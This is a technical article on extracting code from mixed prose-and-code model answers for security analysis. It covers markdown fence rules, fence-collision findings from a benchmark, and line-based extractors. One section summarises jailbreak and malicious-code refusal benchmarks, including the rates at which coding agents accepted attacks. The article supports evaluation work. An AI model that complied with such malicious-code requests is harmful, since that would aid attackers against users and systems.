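# Isolating and Reassembling Code from Mixed Prose Answers for Security Analysis

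## What a security tool needs from a written answer

Large language models tend to answer programming questions with a mix of prose and code. An answer may contain an introductory sentence, a block of code, a paragraph on how it works, and sometimes a second block that corrects the first. Most programs that check code for security problems cannot process such an answer because they accept only code. Extraction takes the code out of the answer, and reassembly joins its pieces and supplies what is missing, so that a tool can process the code and the result still applies to the answer the model gave.

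When Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) scanned Python from three GPT models for *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, they chose not to simplify extraction by telling the models to reply with code only, because the extra instruction would change the answers and could invalidate the results. A grader who wants to know how a model responds to ordinary requests has to work with whatever mix of code and prose it returns.

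Two kinds of security evaluation have to separate code from the prose around it. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, Young and Moody (2026) criticize the literature for repeatedly conflating the two. A refusal evaluation concerns deliberate misuse and tests whether a model declines a request for working malicious software. A vulnerability evaluation concerns careless programming and tests whether the code a model writes for a harmless request contains exploitable bugs.

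### Why graders use both a model and a tool

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. It accepts any text, so the code doesn't have to be extracted first. It can tell a refusal from a low-effort attempt, and it can interpret pseudocode, which describes an algorithm in code-like form but doesn't follow any programming language's grammar. It can also notice when something is missing, such as a login check.

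But a judge model only gives an opinion about code that nobody has run. Young and Moody report one of the few attempts to check such opinions. MalwareBench, one of the thirteen collections, compared three judge models with labels that three annotators gave to 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B about 69% and GPT-4o-mini about 67%. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better. None of the thirteen collections reports how far independent raters agree on its refusal labels, so for most of them readers have little basis for assessing the labels.

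Software tools have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A tool with fixed rules gives the same result for the same file every time and usually points to a line. A tool that runs the code records what the program did, which reading cannot establish. But a rule-based tool detects only the flaws its rules describe, and sometimes misses most of those. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analyzers flag about 5% of the insecure programs on one benchmark.

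In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) collected 567 Python snippets from seven AI assistants and searched them for twelve types of weakness with CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis engine. CodeQL's existing queries found no instances of six types, including three that no query covered, so the team prompted GPT-4o to look for those six. GPT-4o accounted for 436 of the 995 weaknesses in the final count.

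Part of that division makes sense, because missing authentication is an absence, which is hard to write down as a pattern. It is odder that GPT-4o reported 51 cases of SQL injection (outside input that becomes part of a database command), since analyzers have looked for that weakness for years and CodeQL reported none. Morkonda and colleagues checked the detections by hand, but each weakness type's count comes from only one method, so the totals don't show how well the two methods would agree on the same weakness. GPT-4o was also one of the seven assistants under test.

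### What each tool takes in

A parser is a program that reads text according to the grammar of one programming language. If the text follows that grammar, the parser builds a syntax tree, a nested structure in which, for example, a function definition contains its parameters and statements, and a return statement contains the expression it returns. Otherwise, an ordinary parser reports an error and stops. Most of the tools below start from a syntax tree, so they usually can't analyze text that fails to parse.

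A static analyzer looks for weaknesses or malicious patterns in code without running it. The simplest kind is a pattern scanner, which compares a file with a list of known bad constructions. A typical example is Bandit, a scanner for Python, which builds a syntax tree for each file and runs a set of plugins over the tree (Rydén, Schiller and colleagues, 2024, *LLMSecCode*). CodeShield, Meta's filter for insecure code in model output, also relies on pattern rules. A pattern scanner needs a file in a language it supports and often nothing more, because a call to a broken hash function looks the same in a fragment as in a finished program. A cruder scanner that searches raw text could run on the whole mixed answer, but it would also match any sentence warning the user against that hash function.

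A data-flow analyzer needs more, because it follows values from where they enter a program to where they could do damage, and so has to know what each name refers to. CodeQL, for example, turns source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, which analysts then query. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, Google's Gemini wrote a function that takes an image name from a web request, adds it to a folder path and sends back the file. CodeQL flagged the function because a visitor could supply a name that leads out of the folder to another file on the machine. To find this flaw, the analyzer has to recognise the variable `request` as the web framework's object, which carries untrusted input. If the import line that identifies `request` is missing, the file still parses, but the analyzer has no starting point from which to trace the visitor's input to the file system.

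A sandbox is an isolated environment where a grader runs untrusted code and watches it. It is often a Docker container, which gives a program its own file system and limited access to the host. The program must be able to start, so the sandbox must have the right interpreter or compiler and the libraries the code imports. Something in the code must also call the functions of interest.

None of these tools can do much with a reply like this one:

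~~~~text
Here is a word counter:

```python
def count_words(text):
    return len(text.split())
```

It splits on spaces, tabs and line breaks.
~~~~

If a grader saves the reply unchanged as `answer.py`, Python's parser accepts "Here is a" as a valid comparison, because `is` is an operator, and then fails at "word". This leaves no syntax tree for Bandit to inspect. In a sandbox, the interpreter exits with a syntax error before it executes anything. If the grader removes the first sentence, the parser fails at the row of backticks instead, because the backtick has no meaning in Python 3.

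The worse outcome is that the pipeline continues after the scanner fails to parse a file. The scanner then lists no weaknesses, and a script that only counts weaknesses will record the program as clean. Bruni and colleagues discard code that cannot be parsed to avoid rewarding broken syntax as secure code.

### From answer to verdict

Getting a usable result takes six steps, in this order:

1. Find the code. It often sits in a fenced block, which is text between two lines of backticks or tildes that markdown treats as code. The program that takes it out is an extractor.
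2. Identify the language. The text after the opening fence, called the info string, usually names it. In the example above it is `python`.
3. Relate the pieces. Two blocks in one answer may be two files of a project, two versions of the same function, or a program and its sample output.
4. Complete them. Models leave out imports and helper functions, or write a placeholder such as "rest unchanged" where earlier lines should stand (an elision). A grader may have to invent a minimal declaration, a stub, in place of what is missing.
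5. Run the tool.
6. Interpret the result, which includes recording an answer as unanalyzable when no tool could process it. That is a different result from "nothing found".

Published pipelines often skip the third step or leave it to the model under test. Rydén and colleagues take the first code block and ignore the rest, because they consider it too hard to put several blocks in the right order without intelligence. If they find no block, they test the entire reply to give the model a chance. Bruni and colleagues accept a single block, but when an answer has several, they send the model a follow-up request for one valid Python file. The model then reassembles the code itself, and the scanned code comes from a second answer.

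Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) analyze every snippet separately in *WildCode Revisited*, although a typical conversation in their data contains about two. Three scanner rules for double-free and use-after-free bugs never fired on their C and C++ code. They point out that such bugs usually involve several functions or files, and that a novice who requests fragments one at a time and joins them may well introduce some. Scanning the fragments separately cannot reveal bugs that arise only when they are joined.

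Much confusion in this area comes from using one word, usually "valid", for four different properties. Code is *extractable* if a program can determine where it begins and ends. It is *parseable* if a parser for its language accepts it. It is *analyzable* if a particular analyzer can compute the result the grader wants. Gemini's function without its import is therefore analyzable if the grader wants to find a banned call, but not if the grader wants to trace the path from web request to file. Code is *runnable* if it starts in some available environment and reaches the behaviour the grader wants to observe.

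Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the ones before it. Once extracted from its code fence, the word counter parses and loads without an error, but running it in a sandbox will reveal nothing because no line calls the function. A script may run in a language that the grader has no analyzer for. Bruni and colleagues found code that Python's own parser accepted but the scanners reported as having syntax problems. Parsers can also accept text that wasn't meant as code, such as the one-word reply "Done", which is valid Python because it is a bare variable name. Bruni and colleagues also require a syntax tree of height above two, presumably to exclude near-empty parses.

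Failures at any of these points can change the sample as well as the score. Before their experiment, Bruni and colleagues removed the prompts that frequently produced nothing scannable, which left 202. This is reasonable for comparing prompts with each other, but it means that their figures describe requests that tend to yield complete programs.

### How the malicious-code collections grade answers

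The thirteen collections in Young and Moody's review show how little agreement there is on which property matters. Some graders never look past the text of the answer and others insist on running the code. These six cover most of the range:

| Collection | What grades the answer | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | A model judge, with 300 human-labelled examples to calibrate it | The text |
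| MalwareBench | A model judge that marks refusal, then quality on four levels | The text |
| Scam2Prompt | Services that list malicious web addresses | Any address in the code |
| RedCode | VirusTotal, which passes a file to many antivirus engines, for generated programs; fixed scripts in Docker for executed ones | A file, or code that runs |
| CIRCLE | Automated scoring of execution traces from hosted code interpreters | Code that runs |
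| JAWS-Bench | Four stages: compliance, attack success, syntax, execution | The text, then code that parses, then code that runs |

Extraction is easiest for Scam2Prompt, since a web address is a string that can be recovered even from code too damaged to parse. It is hardest for JAWS-Bench, whose results suggest that the reported success rate depends heavily on where a grader stops. Given a text prompt and an empty workspace, coding agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, while 27% ran from end to end. Either figure could be reported as the main result. Young and Moody conclude that rates from different collections measure different things even when they share a name, and do not pool them.

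JAWS-Bench tests agents that work in a workspace of files, so a faulty extractor is an unlikely cause of that gap. In a question-and-answer evaluation, it would be a plausible cause. An extractor that drops an import lowers the share of running programs just as a weaker model would, and readers can't tell the two apart from the final percentage.

### Where the problem arises

Coding agents that write files directly avoid much of this work. For tasks on whole repositories, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, the output is "no longer an isolated snippet" but a patch, a set of changes that applies directly to an existing codebase. Their procedure never has to search for code. A test harness applies the patch in a container and runs the project's tests. CodeQL then scans the repository with and without the patch, and the team lists which findings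 the patch added or removed. The language is known in advance and the surrounding declarations are already in place.

Some coding agents also have to extract code from written replies. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of thirteen open-source agents, describes one, Aider, that gives the model no tools to call. The model writes its edits as text in a set format, and Aider parses them out of the reply.

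Evaluations that ask one question and grade one reply have no repository to draw on, and most of the thirteen malicious-code collections work this way. Extraction is also needed outside research. *LatentMD* (2026) notes that automated systems increasingly read models' markdown and extract code blocks for reuse.

Chat logs are the least tidy case, because nobody designed the questions to produce scannable code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used WildChat, a public archive of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Of 837,989 conversations, 82,843, or roughly one in ten, contained code from the model. The models are long out of date, but the format of their answers is familiar. They put code between backticks, and the language name was often missing or wrong. The team kept passages between triple backticks and excluded those between single backticks, which were mostly a line or less.

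## Finding code inside markdown fences

Most of the code in a model's answer is inside markdown fences, so an extractor has to find where each fenced block starts and ends. Errors can occur when the extractor's rules are cruder than markdown's own, or when the model's fences enclose something other than the intended code.

### What opens and closes a fence

CommonMark is a detailed specification of markdown that many programs follow. GitHub builds its own dialect on it and keeps the same fence rules:

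- An opening fence is a line that starts with at least three backticks or at least three tildes, after no more than three spaces. Any text after them is the info string. After backticks, the info string may not contain another backtick.
- A closing fence uses the same character, at least as many times as the opening fence, again after no more than three spaces. Only spaces or tabs may follow it, so a line with an info string never closes a block.
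- If no closing fence comes, the block runs to the end of the document, or to the end of the quotation or list item that contains it.

Everything between the two fences is literal text, so blocks do not nest. A line such as `` ```python `` inside an open block does not start a new one. To show a fence inside a block, a writer needs to make the outer fence longer or use the other fence character.

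Markdown programs differ on how long a closing fence must be. Python-Markdown's *Fenced Code Blocks* requires it to have exactly as many characters as the opening fence, so four backticks don't close a block opened with three. A contributor to the CommonMark forum asked for the same rule in *Require closing fence to have precisely the same length as opening fence*. A defender of the looser rule replied that readers can easily see when one line is longer than another. Either rule works, but a grader who reports using "a markdown parser" should name the parser.

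The rule about missing closing fences is more contentious. In *Insist that code fenced blocks are properly closed*, another forum thread, a parser developer objects that text should stay text unless the writer clearly marks it otherwise, as unclosed emphasis does. The rule matters in a case from *A problem with backtick code fences*, where a line of prose begins with three backticks, meant to end a piece of inline code, and continues with a sentence. Under the specification, the line opens a block, the sentence becomes its info string, and the rest of the document becomes code. If a model wrote such a line, the extractor would pass the explanation that followed to the analyzer as source code.

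### Three extractors and one answer

The shortest extractor is a regular expression such as `` ```\w*\n(.*?)``` ``. It matches three backticks, an optional language name and a line break, then captures all the text up to the next three backticks. The closing backticks can appear anywhere, even in the middle of a line.

A second method reads the answer line by line and switches between prose and code whenever a line starts with three backticks, after any leading spaces. PtcRunner, a library that runs small Lisp programs written by a model, reads line by line because a regular expression mishandles backticks inside strings.

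The third method uses a markdown parser, which applies all the rules above. The markdown style checker rumdl detects code blocks this way in *code_block_utils.rs*. The file's comments list the cases that need a parser, including nested fences, mixed fence characters and code indented inside lists.

This answer separates the three:

~~~~text
This helper puts code between fences:

```python
FENCE = "```"

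def wrap(code):
    """Return fenced code, for example:

    ```
    x = 1
    ```
    """
    return FENCE + "\n" + code + "\n" + FENCE
```
~~~~

| Extractor | What it returns | Does it parse as Python? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | `FENCE = "` and, separately, `x = 1` | The first piece doesn't; the second does, once the extractor trims the spaces around it |
| Split on fence lines | The code down to "for example:", then the closing quotes and the `return` line | Neither piece does |
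| Markdown parser | The whole program | Yes |

The regular expression's error is the most harmful here because its output, `x = 1`, is a valid program with nothing wrong in it. A scanner would accept the file and report no weaknesses, although the file doesn't contain the function.

The parser succeeds only because the fences in the docstring are indented four spaces, and a closing fence can be indented at most three. If the docstring had not been indented, its first fence would have ended the block for the parser too.

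### When a model's fences collide

*LatentMD* (September 2026), a benchmark from Seoul National University, measures how often models write fences that fail to mark the intended content. Its 4,179 prompts mostly ask for a markdown document that solves a small programming task. The team gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected about 37,600 answers.

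The main set has 2,160 of these prompts, built from 180 tasks. A third of the prompts tell the model to wrap its entire answer in a fenced markdown block, a third forbid this, and a third don't mention it. Within each third, some prompts ask for ordinary code examples, and others also ask for the raw markdown source of those examples, so the model has to write fences as text.

The benchmark distinguishes three boundary errors:

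- *Premature closure:* the fences don't balance, and a bare fence inside the outer block is long enough to close it early.
- *Unclosed fence:* the fences don't balance, and there is no such bare fence inside.
- *Latent collision:* the fences balance, but the outer fence is no longer than a run of the same character inside it.

The balance check behind these definitions pairs fences like brackets, so a tagged fence opens a new level inside the current one. CommonMark has no such levels. When a three-backtick block contains another three-backtick block, a conforming parser ends the outer block at the inner block's closing fence. Many latent collisions are therefore premature closures in such a parser. The check also passes some broken documents. Among answers with nested fences that the benchmark scored as free of boundary errors, 41.0% were still visibly corrupted when rendered.

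Of the 19,128 complete answers to the main prompts, 38.0% had correct content but broken boundaries. Content counted as correct if it included at least two headings, a code block with the requested language name and enough nested examples, whether or not the code worked. The rate ranged from 1.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 73.8% for Gemma 3 27B. Only 15.5% of Gemma 2 9B's answers passed the content check, so its low rate does not count in its favor.

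Several comparisons support the team's view that most failures come from identical delimiters colliding. Boundaries failed in 8.1% of cases when models obeyed an instruction not to wrap the answer, and in 95.5% when models were told to wrap it. When the team paired answers to the same task, the unwrapped answer passed and the wrapped one failed in 4,509 pairs, while the reverse happened in only four.

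But wrapping also adds a level of nesting, so the team kept the nesting and varied the fences. With instructions to use backticks throughout, 7.2% of answers had correct boundaries. The share was 22.2% with backticks outside and tildes inside, and 35.3% with tildes outside and backticks inside. In another test, asking for four backticks in the outer fence instead of three raised the share from 10.3% to 32.4%, and asking for five raised it to 28.4%.

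The many failures that remained in the mixed-character test may have happened mostly because models ignored the instruction, though the team takes them as evidence that collision isn't the only cause. An outer fence automatically passes the length check when the inner fence uses a different character, yet the outer fence passed in only 20.3% and 35.3% of answers.

Python has a similar weakness in its triple quotes, which open and close a string with the same three characters. The team asked for a function whose docstring mentions the triple quote. None of the functions from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash parsed, because the quotes ended the docstring early. JSON, whose opening and closing braces differ, parsed every time at every depth of nesting. The three smallest models did best on the Python task, at 97.8%, but some may have left the triple quote out, since the test checks only that the code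 parses. The JSON result isn't a reason for graders to request code inside JSON strings, because the test varied only the nesting of braces.

For extraction, the most relevant test ran three extractors on the main answers. It counted an answer as damaged if any block the model evidently meant to write came out truncated, contaminated, missing or merged with another. The shares of damaged answers were:

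| Boundary error | Markdown parser | Regular expression | Split on fence lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain documents) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Premature closure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unclosed fence | 84.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Latent collision | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A better extractor hardly helps when the fences are wrong. An answer counts as damaged if even one of its code blocks is damaged, so these percentages don't measure how much code was lost.

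### A slide deck, line by line

One example in *LatentMD* started with a real user's request for a four-slide presentation on bit masks, written as a markdown file for the slide framework reveal.js. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its 95-line answer in three backticks and used three backticks again for the C examples inside.

| Line | Text | What the model meant | What a conforming parser does |
|---|---|---|---|
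| 1 | `` ```markdown `` | Open the file | Opens a block |
| 19 | `` ```c `` | Open the first C example | Treats the line as text, because a block is already open |
| 23 | `` ``` `` | Close the C example | Closes the block from line 1 |
| 25 | `### Common Uses:` | Continue the file | Starts a heading outside any block |
| 95 | `` ``` `` | Close the file | Opens a new block |

The parser-based extractor in the test takes the first block, lines 2 to 22, which holds about half of the deck and breaks off inside the first C example. The truncated deck still looks like a plausible presentation on screen, so the user gets no warning.

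A security grader would need the C code rather than the deck, so the choice of extractor matters more here than the table of damage rates suggests. The parser finds five blocks in the answer. One is the remnant of the wrapper, one is the empty block at line 95, and the other three are probably later C examples. If so, an extractor that collects every C block recovers those three and misses only the first C example, which is inside a block labelled `markdown`.

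The regular expression and the line splitter do much worse. They pair line 1 with line 19, then line 23 with the next opening fence, and keep mispairing fences to the end. If the later examples use the same fences, they return the text between the examples and none of the C code.

### Newer models and real requests

The team later ran the main prompts on seven newer models, the latest available in July 2026. In the table, the first column of results shows how often a model wrapped its answer when the prompt didn't mention wrapping. The second gives boundary failures when the model was told to wrap its answer, and the third gives answers with correct content but broken boundaries.

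| Model | Wrapped unasked | Failure when ordered to wrap | Correct content, broken boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.1% | 96.0% | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 98.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 99.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 97.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 97.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.4% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
| Nine earlier models | 36.9% | 95.5% | 38.0% |

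Six of the seven models are no better than their predecessors at closing a wrapper correctly. Their overall failure rates fell because they seldom add a wrapper without being asked. A third of the main prompts ask for one, so a model that fails only on those prompts can still have a failure rate close to 33%.

Claude Sonnet 5 improved, but mainly on the most common case, inner fences of three backticks. When the prompt required these, it chose a longer outer fence 86.1% of the time, compared with only 6.2% for inner fences of four backticks and 21.1% for five. It seems to have learned to put four backticks around three, but not the general rule that the outer fence should be longer than the inner one.

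None of these rates estimates how often fences break in everyday use. For a closer estimate, the team searched 1.84 million conversations in two public chat archives and kept 248 requests for a markdown document likely to contain fenced code. Sixteen models gave 3,798 complete answers, and boundaries failed in 1.97% of them. The failure rate was 17.5% (48 of 274) when the model had wrapped the entire answer in a fence and 0.77% (27 of 3,524) when it hadn't. Wrapped answers were 7% of the total but produced almost two thirds of the failures.

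Much of the gap between 38.0% and 1.97% comes from the prompts. A third of the benchmark's main prompts require a wrapper and half ask for raw markdown source, which real users rarely do. The earlier models also used wrappers far less often on real requests than on benchmark prompts that left the choice open.

An answer wrapped in a markdown fence breaks only if a fence inside it conflicts with the outer one. The benchmark always asks for code in the document, and 85.8% of the answers that models wrapped without being asked had correct content but broken boundaries. The wrapped answers to real requests probably contained fewer inner fences.

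The newer models put answers in markdown fences unasked more often on real requests than on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 never did so on the benchmark, but did in 6.2% of its answers to real requests. GPT-5.6's rate was 0.6% on the benchmark and 13.7% on real requests.

Even 1.97% probably overestimates the failure rate for a security evaluation that asks ordinary programming questions, since the team chose these requests because they call for a markdown document. Ten of the team's thirty handwritten prompts covered everyday topics such as setting up a database or adding a login system, and no model broke a fence on any of them. Ten others were about markdown syntax itself, and between 11% and 56% of answers to those failed, depending on the prompt. Most evaluations will therefore lose more code to a crude extractor than to colliding fences.

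The exception is comparing models with similar scores. On the real requests, boundaries failed in 0.4% of Gemma 4 31B's answers and 3.7% of GPT-5.6's. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but a gap of that size could be mistaken for a small difference in how securely two models write code.

### Unfinished answers and reasoning traces

All these rates exclude answers that stopped at the output limit. Across the full benchmark, the nine original models produced 608 such answers, 503 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the main prompts, that model reached the limit in 26.1% of its Go answers and 2.2% of its shell answers. Discarding unfinished answers would therefore remove far more Go than shell from its sample.

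An answer that stops in the middle of a program leaves its fence open. The disputed CommonMark rule is useful here because the rest of the answer is code. The regular expression above needs a closing fence, so it would match nothing or, if the answer had an earlier, complete block, return that block and silently drop the unfinished program.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), a study of models correcting their own failed programs, uses an extractor that accepts unclosed fences for this reason. Code recovered from an unfinished answer will often end mid-statement, so it may still fail to parse.

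An open fence in an answer that ended normally has a different cause. In *LatentMD*, fewer than 0.2% of answers had no further fence after the opening one, and nearly all the unclosed-fence errors came from fences that the model had paired wrongly earlier. The last open block may then contain the closing explanation, with the code somewhere above it. Model providers commonly report why generation stopped, and an extractor should check this before deciding how to treat an open fence.

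Some reasoning models print their working before the answer, usually between a pair of tags, and this working can include fenced drafts. An extractor that takes the first block would then pass on a discarded draft for grading. Arimbur's extractor deletes the tagged text before it looks for fences. The order matters because drafts can't be distinguished from the final version once the blocks have been extracted.

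Even so, Arimbur reports that reasoning text in Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies occasionally interfered with extraction. The model solved 73.2% of a set of short Python problems on its first attempt, against 86.6% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arimbur attributes the lower score to the reasoning text, but it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap comes from extraction. Deleting the reasoning can also fail if the model reaches its output limit partway through it. The closing tag is then missing, so a pattern that requires both tags matches nothing and leaves the draft in place.

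PtcRunner goes further and removes any text before a code block, whether or not it has tags. It does this only in the conversation history it sends back to the model, and keeps the raw reply in its logs. A security grader should keep the raw reply too, since the removed text may contain a refusal or a warning about the code.

### Preventing and repairing collisions

The standard remedy for nested fences is a longer outer fence. GitHub's *Fenced code blocks* recommends putting triple backticks inside quadruple ones. This works under the specification as long as the outer fence is longer than every fence inside it, but getting models to do it is difficult.

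In *LatentMD*, boundaries failed in 96% of answers to a set of wrapping prompts without any hint. Telling the models to use at least four backticks for the outer fence lowered this to 65%. Stating the general rule lowered the rate by 23 points, and showing an example of correct nesting lowered it by 8. The benefit varied widely by model. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 21.3% of answers across the three hints, while GLM-4.7 failed in 97.4%.

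Instructing models to use tildes for all code blocks also helped, raising the share of correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. The reason isn't obvious, because a model that followed the instruction fully would have produced the same collision as before, with tildes in place of backticks. Perhaps many models changed only the outer fence. Asking for tildes outside and backticks inside is the sounder instruction, and it did about as well, at 35.3%.

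All these remedies change the prompt, which Bruni and colleagues avoided because they worried it might change the answers. A grader with the same concern has to repair the fences after the model has answered.

PtcRunner makes some simple repairs, such as accepting a closing tag like `</clojure>` in place of a fence and removing invisible characters. It also turns curly quotation marks into straight ones, which can make broken code parse but alters any string that was meant to contain curly ones. A grader should record such changes, because the tool is no longer analyzing exactly what the model wrote.

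A fence wrapped around a whole answer can collide with the code fences inside it. If an answer begins with a fence labelled `markdown` and ends with a bare one, the extractor can remove both lines and parse what remains. In the slide deck, line 19 then opens a C block and line 23 closes it, as intended. If a fence is still open at the end, the removed lines were probably not a wrapper, and the extractor should return to the original text.

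None of the three extractors in the team's test does this, so its success rate is unknown. But it suits the most common error, latent collisions, which made up 19 of the newer models' 21 failures on real requests.

The repair can still go wrong when the inner fences have no language name. For example, an answer might contain four fence lines, the first labelled `markdown` and the other three bare. This could be one markdown file with a code block inside, or a markdown block followed by a separate code block, and the fences balance either way. A grader can run the tool on both versions, but if the results differ, the grader can't tell from the fences alone which result applies to the answer.

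## Finding code that no fence marks

Some answers contain code with no fence, or with only one of the two fence lines. An extractor then has to label each line as code or prose. If a line contains both, as in "run `pip install flask` first", it has to label individual tokens (names, words and symbols) instead. Most extractors label only whole lines, which is enough to extract a program and loses only short inline snippets.

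### Text that resembles code

Several kinds of text look like code but don't belong in the program:

- A sentence can name a function, such as "`count_words` ignores punctuation", without containing anything to scan.
- Program output often parses. The number `42` and the printed dictionary `{'a': 3}` are both valid Python.
- Error logs quote real source lines, so an extractor that keeps them adds stray copies of code, sometimes from a different program.
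- Configuration can pass for code too. Python's parser accepts `debug = true` as an assignment, even if the line comes from a settings file.

Configuration needs a label and its own file. It shouldn't be discarded with the prose, because a debug mode left on may be the weakness the grader is looking for.

Console sessions mix commands with their results:

```text
>>> total = 3
>>> total * 2
6
```

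Python's console puts `>>>` before a command and `...` before its continuation, so an extractor can keep those lines, strip the prompts and drop the other lines. A dollar sign usually marks a shell command, but `#` can mark an administrator's shell command, a comment in a script or a heading in markdown.

### A six-line example

This unfenced answer has three lines of code, from line 2 to line 4:

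```text
Here is a line counter:
import sys
total = len(sys.stdin.readlines())
print(total)
Input is required
Use it for short files, not for huge ones.
```

Line 5 is an English sentence without its full stop. It is also valid Python: a comparison of two variables, `Input` and `required`.

### Island grammars

An island grammar describes only the constructs the extractor is looking for, called islands, and skips everything else as water. Okuda and Chiba (2020) explain the technique with a small programming language. Adapted to this answer, the main rules would be:

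```text
answer <- sea*
sea    <- island / water
island <- import_stmt / assignment / call
water  <- STRING / .
```

The slash means "try the left side first", and the dot matches any single character. At the start of the answer, the parser looks for an import, an assignment or a function call. It finds none, so it skips the letter H and tries again at the next character. It repeats this until it reaches `import sys`, which it records as an island. With suitable rules for the three islands, it returns lines 2 to 4 and skips the English, including line 5, because a comparison isn't on the list.

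Okuda and Chiba point out that without the `STRING` rule, the parser would mistake an if statement inside quotation marks for a real one. In a mixed answer, however, if the rule also covers single quotes, the apostrophe in "don't" opens a string, and the parser skips everything up to the next apostrophe, possibly including the program. Limiting strings to one line prevents most of this loss.

Keywords need similar care. Okuda and Chiba's small grammar makes spaces after a keyword optional, and an import rule written that way would parse "important" as an import of a module named `ant`.

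It is harder to handle the uninteresting text inside an island, such as the expression to the right of an equals sign. Okuda and Chiba call this text a lake. The parser has to skip it without running past the end of the statement, so the grammar needs a list of every symbol at which skipping stops. Their parser generator produces that list automatically. Excluding parsers whose islands were expressions, their test parsers needed on average 42% fewer rules than a full grammar for Java and 89% fewer for Python.

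Island parsing suits damaged answers because it tolerates syntax errors in the text it skips. But it returns only the constructs it is set up to recognize, called islands, and drops the rest of the model's program. A security grader should therefore use the islands to locate the code, then copy the complete lines around them from the answer.

### Line scoring

Line scoring adds points to a line for features of code and subtracts points for features of prose. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) built such an extractor for *CodeTransBenchmark*, which tests how well eight small open models translate programs between languages. A line gains a point for each programming keyword and each operator, and more for brackets, indentation, names in `snake_case` and parentheses that directly follow a word. It loses two points for each piece of inline code in backticks, five for a bullet or list number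 and twenty for a typical opening such as "Here is". Fence lines score zero. The extractor uses fences where it can and falls back on the scores when fences are missing or don't balance.

That scheme doesn't penalise ordinary English words, but a stricter version could subtract a point for each one that isn't also a keyword. The table scores the six lines with a simplified scheme that gives one point for each Python keyword, each operator and each parenthesis that directly follows a word, and a fixed −20 for a known opening.

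| Line | Text | Points | Points after subtracting English words | In the longest span that parses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Here is a line counter:` | −20 | −20 | No |
| 2 | `import sys` | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | `total = len(sys.stdin.readlines())` | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | `print(total)` | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| 5 | `Input is required` | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| 6 | `Use it for short files, not for huge ones.` | 3 | −3 | No |

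With the simple scheme, line 6 scores as high as the best line of code because "for" and "not" are Python keywords. If the extractor keeps every line that scores above zero, it passes lines 2 to 6 to the parser, which rejects the file. Subtracting English words from the score removes both sentences but also removes `print(total)`, since programmers name things with English words. No threshold separates line 4 from line 5 under either scheme.

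Kowalczuk and colleagues report the scores for one real answer, where the margin is also thin. `import sys` scored 1, and a bulleted explanation of Python's `map()` function scored −3. Without the five-point penalty for its bullet, the explanation would have scored 2 and counted as code.

Neighbouring lines help classify a line. A low-scoring line between two high-scoring ones is probably code, and a lone high-scoring line in a paragraph of English probably isn't. This would identify `print(total)` as code if it were in the middle of a program, but not here, where it is the last line of code and prose follows it.

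### Trial parsing

Trial parsing submits spans of consecutive lines to a real parser, longest first, and keeps the first one the parser accepts. It then repeats the search on the remaining lines. An answer of n lines has n(n + 1)/2 spans, or 21 for six lines and 5,050 for a hundred, so speed is rarely a problem. In the example, the parser rejects lines 1–6, 1–5, 2–6 and 1–4, then accepts 2–5 on the fifth attempt.

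The result includes the sentence "Input is required". This probably wouldn't affect a pattern scanner, but in a sandbox the program would print its total and then crash, because no variable called `Input` exists. If the sentence had come before the code, the program would have crashed before doing anything. An extractor can avoid this by dropping a first or last line that only names or compares variables the code never defines.

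Many valid code fragments don't parse as whole files. A Java statement, for instance, must be inside a method, so the extractor wraps it in a dummy method before parsing. Ahmed, Devanbu and Hellendoorn (2019), in *Learning Lenient Parsing & Typing via Indirect Supervision*, examined 200 code fragments from Stack Overflow and estimated that, even with this wrapping, 28% of such fragments don't parse (95% interval 22% to 35%), because of missing delimiters, dots in place of omitted code and similar faults. People wrote those fragments, so the rate for model-written code may well differ.

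Ahmed and colleagues trained neural networks to repair the errors and parse the result. Repairing the code makes sense in a code editor, where the programmer wants working code. A security grader who repairs code before scanning it has to report the repair, for the same reason as with repaired fences.

Trial parsing's worst property is that it can hide the model's mistakes. If a forty-line function has an extra bracket in its last line, the parser rejects the whole function but accepts the first thirty-nine lines, and the extractor returns these as a clean program. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a model that produced Python samples of which only about a third parsed, and 98.6% of the 36,051 failures had an extra closing bracket. A longest-span search could have turned many of those failures into apparent successes. To prevent this, the extractor can compare the accepted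 span with the lines that the scorer marked as code, and flag the answer if much of the code lies outside the span.

### Learned taggers

A learned tagger replaces the hand-written points with weights derived from labelled examples. *Natural Language or Not (NLoN)* (2018) describes an early one for developers' emails and chat messages. The tagger classifies each line from features such as the proportions of non-letter characters and capitals, and three-character sequences. The training set was limited to 2,000 lines, which a person can label in an hour and forty minutes at three seconds a line.

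Short lines were an early concern because programs that identify human languages need about 25 characters to work well and work best at 60, and many lines of code or chat are shorter than that. When a line contains only a closing brace, a tagger must rely almost entirely on the lines next to it.

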